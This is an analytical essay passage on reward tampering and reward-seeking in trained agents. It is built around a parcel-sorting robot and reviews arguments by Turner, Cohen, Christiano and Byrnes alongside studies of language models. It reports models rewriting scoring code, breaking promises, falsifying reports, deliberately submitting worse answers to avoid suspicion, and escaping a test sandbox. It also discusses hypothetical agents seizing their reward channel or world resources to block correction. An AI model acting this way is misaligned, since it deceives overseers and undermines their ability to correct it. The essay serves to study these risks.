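The argument also assumes that the agent rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of gathering information. The main counterexample is a pessimistic agent that Cohen himself designed in theory, which avoids risky experiments because it plans for the worst of the outcomes it considers plausible. The argument also doesn't apply to a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better actions in a trusted set instead of always taking the best. Cohen doesn't expect ordinary progress in reinforcement learning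 to produce pessimistic agents by accident, and he worries that quantilizers may be too weak to compete. But he is far from certain. In estimates that he deliberately tilted towards optimism, he gave a 40% chance that this assumption fails for at least 40% of the extremely advanced agents that people build without guarding against his argument. He gave every other assumption a lower chance of failing that widely.

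The next assumption is that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis. A chess program probably does, because "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory in which the program runs on a computer on Earth and gets a reward when a certain memory cell takes a certain value. If each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its starting probability, and the theory about the computer needs 1,000 extra bits, then no realistic future is long enough to make a test worthwhile. Cohen answers that an agent doing economically useful work has to understand cameras and computers anyway. If the proximal hypothesis then takes only ten more bits to state than the distal one, p is about one in a thousand, and the test's expected gain makes up for its expected loss over about 1,500 steps.

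One of the podcast's hosts asks whether designers could teach the agent the difference by holding paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that the resulting number doesn't count. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis would fit the new data with a small amendment, that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. But he concedes that enough such complications might make the proximal hypothesis so unwieldy that the agent would never consider it, and he would like someone to investigate. This seems to be the assumption that designers have the best chance of breaking by changing only the training data. Cohen suspects that breaking it would have a drawback, because an agent that rules out reasonable hypotheses without evidence is likely to do so on other subjects too.

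The agent must also have a way to experiment without giving up much reward. A chess program can only move pieces, and it is hard to see how a move could test a theory about memory cells. Designers could try to put a real-world agent in a similar position, for example with tamper-proof wiring. Cohen replies that they would have to block every such experiment, including the ones they haven't thought of, while the agent needs to find only one. He accepts that a short planning horizon would help. In the example with the box, an agent that cares about only five more rewards has no reason to test unless it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above 30%. An agent that no longer learns couldn't use the result of an experiment, but Cohen expects few developers to give up continued learning without a good reason.

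The last two assumptions concern what happens after the test. One is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument could show to be impossible. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent wherever winning is possible. Together they lead to the conclusion that the agent would take control of the world's resources to make sure nobody ever interferes with its camera. The host suggests that the agent could more easily hack its own memory. Cohen answers that people would soon shut such an agent down, so it would still want to secure its position, even if doing so only cut the risk of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million.

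Cohen has proposed getting around the first of these two assumptions by sealing the agent and its human operator in a room until the episode ends. He thinks this could work, but doubts that many developers would go to the trouble unless a law required it. A robot can tamper by holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera even if neither assumption is true.

### What mislabelled parcels teach a robot to want

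Cohen's agent is built to choose actions by the reward it predicts for them. A network trained by policy gradients is not built to do this, though it might learn to. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents, and Christiano challenges him on this in the comments.

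Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy such as "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to get more reward than one that tries to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, finds it plausible that the agent learns to care about the task if reward and task almost always coincide and differ only when the AI seizes control of its reward. He finds this less plausible if small differences come up all the time. Suppose one parcel in 100 has the wrong label. A robot that takes every parcel to its proper bin averages a reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 per parcel, and a robot that pursues reward averages 1. The gap is small, but training keeps pushing towards the pursuit of reward.

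Turner responds to the selection argument by arguing that training selects equally strongly for anything that coincides with reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as much as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet humans don't generally try to maximise it.

His point holds only for things that accompany reward exactly. Taking parcels to their proper bins doesn't, but matching each parcel's label to its bin does. A robot that cares only about matching labels also averages 1 per parcel, and it has no reason to go to the console. So the mislabelled parcels select against the intended task without favouring reward-seeking over label-matching. To favour reward-seeking, training would also have to break the link between label-matching and reward, perhaps with a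 scanner that misreads some labels, and later with a warehouse that uses no labels. A label-matching robot would need a new rule after each change, while a reward-seeking robot would only need a new prediction of what leads to reward.

Turner also allows that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking on every task, while reinforcing each task-specific habit only in its own context. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves. Finnveden's example is an AI trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will make the human give it the highest reward. This case is harder for Turner than the parcels, because no label always agrees with the human's rating. Byrnes points out that training doesn't always favour the policy that earns slightly more reward. For example,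 regularization, which penalises some settings of the network's weights, could favour a policy that earns a little less.

Turner's other argument is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so if a robot has never thought about reward, it has no such thoughts to strengthen. A network that learns to leave a maze has to tell exits from walls, but doesn't have to represent the place in memory where a computer stores its reward. Christiano objects that, by the same reasoning, a language model that starts out with word statistics should never begin to represent what words mean. Turner answers that a model trained on text receives exact gradients towards the right output, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. This is a good reason to expect a slower start in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that thoughts about reward will never form.

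If Christiano is right, two robots trained with the same seed on the same parcels could both learn to pursue reward in general. If both then predict that an edited console gives a high reward, each will walk to its own console, even if one of the consoles gives nothing when edited.

### Language models know about reward before they receive any

Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. In 2022, he reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. He said at the time that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models learn to predict vast amounts of text, including text about reinforcement learning and AI systems that hack their rewards. Turner now accepts that such a model may already have thoughts about reward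 that training could strengthen. He also worries that a model may have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may act on it once it sees itself as a smart AI.

If a language model controls the parcel robot, it may have learned from its training texts that a program's settings are often in an editable file and that a higher number there would mean more reward. On its first day at work, the robot could form a plan to tamper. The plan would be the same in both warehouses, because the model was trained on the same texts in either case.

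Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a model into a reward optimizer. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system choosing reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks, and also trying to influence the reward signal itself. The system must not have had instructions or demonstrations telling it to maximise reward. In his view, models that write a test's expected answers into their code don't count, because they game the task without tampering with the reward signal.

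According to an argument attributed to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, Turner's restriction to model-free methods rules out less than it seems to, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that itself plans for reward. In the example, the left of two buttons gives a reward of 1 more often than the right. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to press the left button. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the buttons, it keeps pressing left forever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn to adapt if it also receives its past rewards as an input and trains through many swaps. Even with its weights frozen, it then presses the wrong button about five times after a swap before switching to the other.

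A short calculation shows why the network might wait that long. Suppose the better button gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 999. Each failure is four times as likely if the buttons have been swapped, so it multiplies the odds by four. After four failures the odds are 256 to 999, and after five they are 1,024 to 999, so a swap is then slightly more likely than not. The network has learned to approximate this kind of reasoning, even though REINFORCE contains no model of the buttons.

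If training also includes a sign that names the better button, the network can learn to follow the sign and switch buttons without a single failure. A robot trained this way might act on a notice about the console's reward before it had ever reached the console, even if the notice were false.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The robot acts on a belief about reward in all of these cases except the planner with the scoring program, so a test has to change that belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader prefers. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

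Some models already mention graders in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such passages are hard to interpret because, as Turner points out, a model that writes about getting a high reward may want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, or be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well. A model may also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

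The researchers therefore took two copies of the same model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For the other copy, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only the preferences, never how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had read about. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise that it was being tested.

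The final version described two opposing authorities because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that earlier version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that follows the grader's preference might do so because it infers that users share that preference.

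The main tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Changing the belief from honesty to task completion thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on. A second task, in which the model can falsify a report, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

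The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before it saw any of the documents, so the clearest change is the drop to 9% once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Both versions of the documents also reduced promise-breaking in the early model, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

The honesty experiment extended a larger one, in which Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts over harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They covered every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and an invented European law. Across four versions of o3, saved from early to late in training, the model on average increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This is good evidence that training increased the influence of beliefs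 about the grader in particular, although the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

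The real grader was the same for both copies of each model, and only the documents differed, so the differences in behaviour came from predicted reward. None of these results meets Turner's standard, because the models were choosing how to write code or whether to keep a promise, not whether to alter the grader. On the researchers' own reward-seeking tasks, though, the o3 versions opened a grading script or searched for one in up to a third of runs.

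## Why an agent may foresee the reward of tampering and still avoid it

The parcel robot can predict that an edited console would give a high reward and still not go there. Many people know cocaine would feel intensely good and have never tried it, because they foresee what addiction would do to everything else they care about. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a capable agent could treat its own reward channel the same way.

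### The argument from present aims

Turner's example is an AI that learns to put trash in a trash can. A person presses a button each time it succeeds, and each press triggers a learning update. Turner expects these updates to give the AI an aim other than reward. When the AI puts trash away, its network is mostly processing trash, cans and movements, so the update strengthens links such as the one from spotting trash to reaching for it. The AI has never pressed the button itself, so no update has strengthened pressing it.

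Later, the AI learns enough to understand its own training. It predicts that if it pressed the button, the update would make it more likely to press again, until it was pressing the button instead of collecting trash. It judges this future, like any other, by whether the trash gets put away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most aims, since becoming an agent that only wants its button pressed would defeat nearly all of them.

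As before, suppose the parcel robot predicts a total reward of 990,000 from walking ten steps to the console and editing the program, and 1,000 from sorting 1,000 parcels. It now also predicts that updates at the console would soon keep it at the keyboard, so it would sort nothing. A robot that compares plans by predicted reward chooses the console. A robot that compares them by parcels in proper bins chooses the conveyor, by 1,000 to 0, and would do so even if the edited program gave a million per step. The two robots make identical predictions. (Engineers can also build an agent to judge plans by its present standards, instead of leaving this to training.)

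The robot avoids editing the program mainly because it expects an update to follow. If no update followed, it would lose only the twenty or so parcels it missed while walking there and back.

### Knowing about a reward without wanting it

A robot can predict a reward of 990,000 for tampering and still not want it if it learns facts and desires separately. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI like this, which learns roughly as a human brain does. One process updates its picture of the world from what it observes, and another updates its desires from the rewards it receives. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gives you a fact but no new desire, whereas if you try an activity and find it very pleasant, you want to do it again. If such an AI reads in a manual that an edited console gives 1,000 per step, it likewise learns a fact,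 but it would not want the reward more until it had received it.

The prediction can still change what the robot does. Suppose the shortest route to its charging point passes so close to the console that it might bump the keyboard. A robot that predicts a high reward from bumping it takes a longer route to protect its aims, while one that predicts no reward takes the short route. The predicted reward keeps the robot away from the console, whereas people who worry about reward-seeking expect it to draw the robot closer. The actual reward matters only if the robot's prediction depends on it.

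### Cannell's objection

In the comments on the essay, Turner describes an agent that has learned to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and that faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. He argues that the agent may avoid the maze because eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, and it would then get fewer raspberries.

Jacob Cannell, one of the commenters, calls this a bizarre combination of abilities. He argues that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it must have a model of the future, and that this model will also predict the reward itself. Any sensible agent with such a model would go for the blueberry unless it had another reason not to. Cannell bets that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would go for it. He doesn't accept people who avoid drugs as a counterexample, because pleasure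 is only one part of what people pursue, and in their long-term plans they aim more at keeping power over their own future.

Turner replies that people knew that vices grow stronger with indulgence well before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. An agent might similarly learn from experience, without calculating its future reward, that some activities come to dominate its behavior.

As Cannell says, an agent that foresees a large update usually has at least a rough idea of the reward behind it, but it may not use that estimate to compare plans. EfficientZero does, because its search adds up predicted rewards, so Cannell would probably win his bet about that program. Cohen's agent does too, but a network trained with policy gradients may not. Cannell's objection therefore refutes Turner's argument for agents that use predicted reward to compare plans. For other agents, the objection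 depends on whether training on rewards teaches a network to pursue reward, which is disputed.

Cannell also argues in the same exchange that, from the agent's position, every newly discovered good plan looks like the blueberry, since it promises more reward than usual and therefore a large update. An agent that avoided all such plans would stop improving. To act as Turner describes, the parcel robot would have to distinguish an update that makes it better at gripping odd-shaped parcels, which serves its aim, from one that makes it fond of the keyboard. This requires a fairly detailed understanding of its own learning, beyond knowing that rewards cause updates.

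### When a weak desire for reward is enough

Turner expects capable agents to want reward to some degree, as a secondary aim. He thinks most people would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they wouldn't enjoy, unless they were really hungry. He also grants that some people care strongly about such feelings.

Whether a secondary desire is harmless depends on how it grows with the amount on offer. Suppose the parcel robot scores plans by a weighted average, with weight w on predicted reward and 1 − w on parcels in proper bins. Staying at the conveyor yields 1,000 of each, so it scores 1,000 for any w. Going to the console scores 990,000w. The robot therefore tampers once w exceeds about 0.001, even though it gives parcels almost a thousand times as much weight as reward. If its desire for reward levels off, so that no amount of reward is worth more to it than 100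 parcels, it stays at the conveyor whatever the console offers. People seem closer to the second pattern, but nobody has shown that trained networks are.

One commenter points out that the drug comparison has exceptions, since some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs, and some become addicts. Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, finds this alarming. He thinks people avoid heroin because others have warned them about it, and he doubts that this strategy would still work for a superintelligence. Turner is more hopeful. Since people differ so much in how easily they become addicted, he thinks competent designers might need only a modest effort to make an agent very resistant. He would also tell the AI early on how pressing the button would change its aims, because that information is useful to it whatever those aims are.

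The argument depends heavily on the condition that designers know what they are doing. Differences between people show that addiction isn't inevitable, but an engineer can't tell from them which features would make a network resistant.

### Reaching the console too early

Turner's argument works only if the agent acquires an aim and understands its own training before it gets a chance to tamper. Suppose the parcel robot, in its first week, is still moving almost at random and happens to hit the keys that edit the program. It has no settled aim to protect and doesn't know that rewards change it. One step at the edited console gives it as much reward as 1,000 correctly sorted parcels, and the updates make it more likely to type again.

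By the time this robot understands its training, it may already aim to stay at the keyboard. It would then try to avoid returning to sorting because it would judge that change by its present aim, just as Turner's AI does when it avoids the button. The argument from present aims implies that an agent would protect whichever aim it acquired first, even a bad one.

Turner's advice to keep the button out of the AI's reach until it understands enough is sensible. But safety then depends on whether the designers can control access and recognize when they can safely stop.

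### Deliberate incomplete exploration

An agent may miss the reward for tampering by chance, but it may also avoid it on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". The agent stays out of certain situations because it foresees that the rewards there would change its desires in a way it doesn't want. Byrnes gives his own avoidance of cigarettes as an example.

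The training record alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of robot, since neither has ever typed at the console. With longer training, the unlucky robot would probably reach the console eventually, while the other would keep avoiding it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that current frontier models can reason explicitly about limiting their own exploration when they know enough about their training.

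Many learning algorithms force an agent to take random actions, which limits its control, but the agent can choose where it is when they happen. One comment on the essay describes an AI that learns to be honest and later realises that tricking people would also win their approval. It decides to stay several actions away from any trick. Turner approved this as a plausible story. Suppose the parcel robot has a 0.5% chance at each step of accidentally taking any particular action. If it stands at the console one keystroke from the edit, it has a 1-in-200 chance of making the edit at each step. If it stays far enough away that the edit would take three such accidents in a row, the chance over any three steps is about 1 in 8 million.

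An agent can't keep away from a tempting situation that is part of its job, so Finnveden's doubt about small but constant gaps between task and reward applies here too. The parcel robot can avoid the console, but it has to work at the conveyor. If it handles 5,000 parcels a day and one in 100 has the wrong label, about 50 parcels a day will train it to follow the label even when the label is wrong. Any aim the robot is trying to protect has to survive that training first, as an aim of matching labels would.

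A habit of curiosity could also lead the robot to tamper. Daniel Filan, another commenter, argues that training in a complicated environment should reinforce trying new things in case they turn out to be good. Turner answers that the agent would refine this habit and learn to try new things except those that would obviously change its values for the worse. He is curious about mathematics, for example, but not about a life of crime. He suggests that people find it unpleasant to notice such a change in themselves, which discourages them from exploring that way again. He isn't very confident that this carries over to AI, and the parcel robot shows why it might not. The robot's scoring program responds only to parcels, so it doesn't penalize a change in the robot's aims, and a change caused by the edited console would come with a very high reward.

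Byrnes treats an agent's protection of its current desires as a strong default with exceptions. A man who has spent years on a nuclear disarmament project won't accept a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed. Yet people often welcome changes in their desires and call it growing wiser. An AI could also have other desires that lead it to accept some changes, or it might want to prevent a change and be unable to.

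Whether this behaviour is good for the designers depends on which aim the agent is protecting. If the parcel robot shares the designers' aim, staying away from the console preserves that aim. If it has come to care only about labels, it may avoid the supervisor who could teach it about mislabelled parcels. Byrnes adds that the aim an agent protects may depend on the order in which it learned things, its training environment, or even the random seed. Designers can't determine that aim by inspecting the reward function.

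### Taking the reward to keep the aim

An agent that wants to preserve its aims doesn't always have a reason to avoid reward. A commenter on Turner's essay asked why the agent that likes raspberries wouldn't eat the blueberry so that training wouldn't change it. Byrnes replied that the answer depends on the kind of learning. If training updates the agent step by step, strengthening whatever it has just done, eating the blueberry makes it want blueberries. If training works more like evolution and keeps whichever policy gets the most reward over a whole episode, it may replace an agent that skips the blueberry with one that eats it.

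Suppose engineers run ten parcel robots for a day, keep the one with the highest score and delete the rest. One robot cares about parcels and has no desire for reward, but it predicts that another robot will edit its own console to raise its score. The robot that cares about parcels then has a reason to do the same. It foresees the reward and tampers to avoid being deleted, giving up a day of sorting so that its aims survive into the next round.

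### Seizing the button for protection

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives another reason to tamper. In a remark Turner quotes in a footnote, he says the AI would probably want to control its button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. He classes this as seeking power, not reward.

If the parcel robot wants every parcel in its proper bin, it has an obvious motive of this kind, because each mislabelled parcel brings an update that pushes it towards following labels. It could prevent this by editing the scoring program or keeping the supervisor away from the console, both of which count as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition. Byrnes lists more direct methods an agent could use, such as changing its own learning rate, building a successor with different update code, or giving itself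 a way to inspect updates and reverse them before they take effect.

Whether a robot protects its aims in this way or turns down the reward for Turner's reasons, it has to understand that rewards change it and care about what it will do afterwards. A robot that reasons as Turner hopes could therefore decline the reward and still take over the reward channel, because his argument gives it no reason to leave the channel under someone else's control.

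Making tampering unrewarding wouldn't deter a robot that wants to keep its present aims. If a lock set every later reward to 0 once anyone changed the code, a reward-seeking robot that knew about the lock would stay at the conveyor. But in the simplest form of REINFORCE, a return of 0 produces no update, so triggering the lock would end the very updates that a robot trying to preserve its aims wants to avoid.

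## How greater capability brings tampering states within reach

A robot that sets out to tamper, for whatever reason, has to get to the console and change the program before anyone stops it. Greater capability makes this easier, and the robot can gain that capability without ever receiving a reward for tampering, because opening doors and editing files are also useful in ordinary work.

### Six steps to the console

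Suppose tampering takes six steps. The robot has to leave the conveyor, open the control room door, log in at the console, find the scoring program, change the right line and save the file. If it has a 0.1 chance of getting each step right, it completes all six with probability 0.1⁶, or once in a million attempts. If the chance is 0.5 per step, the probability is 0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. A fivefold increase in the chance of success at each step therefore makes the whole sequence 15,625 times as likely.

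In a thousand attempts during training, the more skilled robot would edit the program about 16 times, and the less skilled one almost certainly never would. The same-seed argument still applies to the less skilled robot, since the reward for tampering never reached its learning algorithm. It stops applying to the more skilled robot at the first successful edit. The reward at the console is the same for both robots and did not contribute to their difference in skill.

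The calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others, but in practice skills tend to go together. If half of all robots could do all six steps and the other half could do none, the average chance per step would still be 0.5, but half of the robots would succeed instead of 1 in 64. Repeated tries also raise the chance of success. If a robot with a 0.1 chance per try can try each step up to five times, its chance of getting through a step is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and it completes the sequence about once in 212 attempts. An equally skilled robot that gets only one try per step succeeds once in a million attempts.

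### Tools, persistence and knowing where to look

Tools can shorten the sequence. A robot that can connect to the console over the warehouse network doesn't have to walk or open doors. If that leaves three steps with a 0.1 chance each, it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. New tools can also let an agent reach states that no sequence of its old actions led to. For example, a language model that could only write replies to a user can edit files once it has a command line.

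Designers don't always know how many actions a tool adds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the test environment installed software packages through an internal service so that they wouldn't need direct internet access. The agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet, and also used it to exchange messages with one another.

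No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board as they were allowed more reasoning. A model that gave up sooner might never have found the board.

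An agent also needs to know where its score comes from. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR uses "reward hacking" for any way of cheating on a task. o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suggests that the rate may be higher because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and o3 ran with different supporting software, so the visible scoring function may explain only part of the difference.

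OpenAI has observed that models appear to become more aware of their situation, including of graders, as they become more capable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly keeps track of whether it can exploit its environment for reward, which can affect what it does.

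Prior knowledge makes an agent more likely to try tampering. A robot that knows nothing about computers has no reason to choose the keystrokes that edit the scoring program over countless others. A language model that has read a lot of code may immediately guess that the expected answers are in a file somewhere. In one of METR's programming tasks, o3 often assumed this and wrote code to read the answers, although METR had given it none. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because it suspected that the model had picked up the habit by cheating in training. If such guesses raise the share of episodes in which an agent tries to tamper from one in 10,000 to one in 100, tampering becomes 100 times as frequent even if the agent is no more skilled.

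### What a powerful training algorithm selects

An online reply to Turner's 2022 essay argues that a sufficiently powerful training algorithm will tend to select a policy that tampers with the reward channel. The channel is part of the environment, so some possible policies tamper with it, and the policies with the highest reward all do. According to the reply, whether an agent ends up tampering also depends on how easily a policy can tamper and on which policies the algorithm favours for other reasons, such as simplicity.

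One commenter agrees that training would reinforce a policy that tampers, but only if the agent actually tampers. When a program runs one of two branches, the gradient contains no information about what the other would have earned. The commenter expects this to hold however strong the algorithm is, and to matter most when the policy is as clever as a human.

The reply is that an algorithm doesn't have to start from the current policy and adjust it slightly. In the most extreme case, the algorithm could itself be a huge network with a powerful world model, and choose which policies to try so as to learn as much as possible from each. A milder version would plan a little and steer the agent towards rewards the agent hadn't noticed. Another commenter suggests that the best tampering policy may be impossible to compute, because the algorithm would have to model itself. But a robot doesn't need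 the best possible edit to get more reward than it would from sorting.

By the same-seed argument, the first commenter is right about any algorithm that learns only from rewards the agent has received. An algorithm with its own world model could choose a tampering policy before any agent had tampered. But unless it could run the real scoring program, it would be acting on a predicted reward rather than the actual one.

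The disagreement matters less as agents become more skilled. Once a robot succeeds at tampering in one attempt out of 64, it will produce the tampering episodes itself, and an ordinary algorithm will reinforce them. Scale has a similar effect. If an algorithm gave a million copies of the less skilled robot one attempt each and kept the copy with the highest score, it would find one successful edit on average.

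### Ngo's claim that tampering is too complex to come first

In a footnote to *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo says he doesn't expect tampering to be a key reason why policies learn bad goals. He argues that tampering with the physical implementation of rewards is such a complex strategy that we should expect it only from agents that are already misaligned, meaning that their final goals correlate poorly with what people want. He makes an exception for agents that learn to manipulate their human supervisors during an episode, but considers this similar enough to other misbehaviour that it rarely needs separate treatment.

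This claim is plausible for the robot with a 0.1 chance at each of six steps. It would hardly ever complete all six by accident, so if it did edit the program, we would suspect that it had been trying to. The claim is weakest where tampering takes a single step.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. In the self-grading condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was its reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but its reward was the true score. In the control condition, it didn't grade itself.

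Africa and Ting first prove that a perfect self-grade is the best choice in the self-grading condition. If a perfect self-grade always brings a reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r < 1, then cheating at any step gains at least 1 − r, whatever the discount rate. The proof concerns the best possible policy, so they then train the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds to see what the models would learn.

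On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The low accuracy isn't surprising, since nothing in the self-grading condition rewards a good summary. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition. The two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether a high grade increased the reward, so the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral still solved about 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades.

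This experiment is close to the comparison between the two warehouses, except that the models reached the tampering state during training. The reward for a high grade differed, and so did the trained models. The experiment is also a counterexample to Ngo's claim, because neither model had to start with a bad goal. A model that happens to grade itself generously gets more reward, and the algorithm makes generous grades more likely. But Africa and Ting gave the models direct access to the reward channel, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would find one by itself.

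### Tests in which models changed the scoring code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether a model would tamper with its reward by itself. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, then tested them on a task where they could edit their own reward function. Turner cites 8 such edits in 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, and takes this as evidence that trained systems aren't motivated to tamper.

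A rate this low could mean that the models seldom tried or that they seldom succeeded. If a model tries in one trial out of 60 and succeeds in one attempt out of 64, it makes about 9 edits in 33,000 trials. A model that always succeeds but tries only once in 4,000 trials makes about 8. Turner's explanation fits only the second model. Greater skill could make the first model tamper up to 64 times as often, but it wouldn't change how often the second one does.

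In METR's tests a year later, o3 changed scoring code much more readily. In one task, it replaced the function that evaluated its programs with one that always reported success. In another, it changed how the scoring code compared two results, so every comparison came out equal. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. In the first two examples, o3 altered the scoring mechanism itself, which doesn't fit Turner's description of the reward hacking seen so far as basically pure gaming. His description does fit some cases, such as when models wrote the expected answers into their programs in tests with *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems with deliberate opportunities to cheat.

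METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, so the scores couldn't have reinforced anything. It infers that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, and then also cheated on tests that looked similar. This is a reasonable guess, but METR didn't observe the training.

The o3 model usually seemed to understand what it was doing. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably thought it had done what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to one task, such as not to cheat, and ran o3 20 times with each, but the instructions made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

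*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a repeat of one of these tasks, in which an AI judge flagged all ten of o3's runs as cheating. Its author suspects that the model didn't understand the task. That may be true of some tasks, but it doesn't explain the ten "no" answers on another.

Skill alone doesn't explain o3's behaviour either. METR paid human programmers to do the same tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one case in which a person cheated as the models did. (People did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them used these.)

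The complexity of tampering depends on who is tampering, which is the important point for Ngo's claim. A robot that presses keys at random would be extremely unlikely to replace an evaluation function, but o3 can do it in a few lines of code. It is also unclear whether a model needs a bad goal to tamper. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever thinking about reward. Under Ngo's definition, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, so an agent with such a habit could tamper without being misaligned.

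### From rewarded shortcuts to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident contains better evidence about training, because OpenAI reviewed the training runs of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, got access to the original and copied it. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

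Another agent had to publish a post on a practice website that showed a particular time. The website had no function for setting the time, so the agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator access and used it to change the time. OpenAI says agents received positive rewards in cases like this too. Both cheating and this kind of probing became more frequent over the training runs OpenAI examined.

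In both examples, the agent gamed its reward function by reaching an outcome that the function already scored highly. Neither agent tampered with the function itself, but both practised skills that tampering also requires. OpenAI notes that people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts, so it is hard to decide which ones to penalise.

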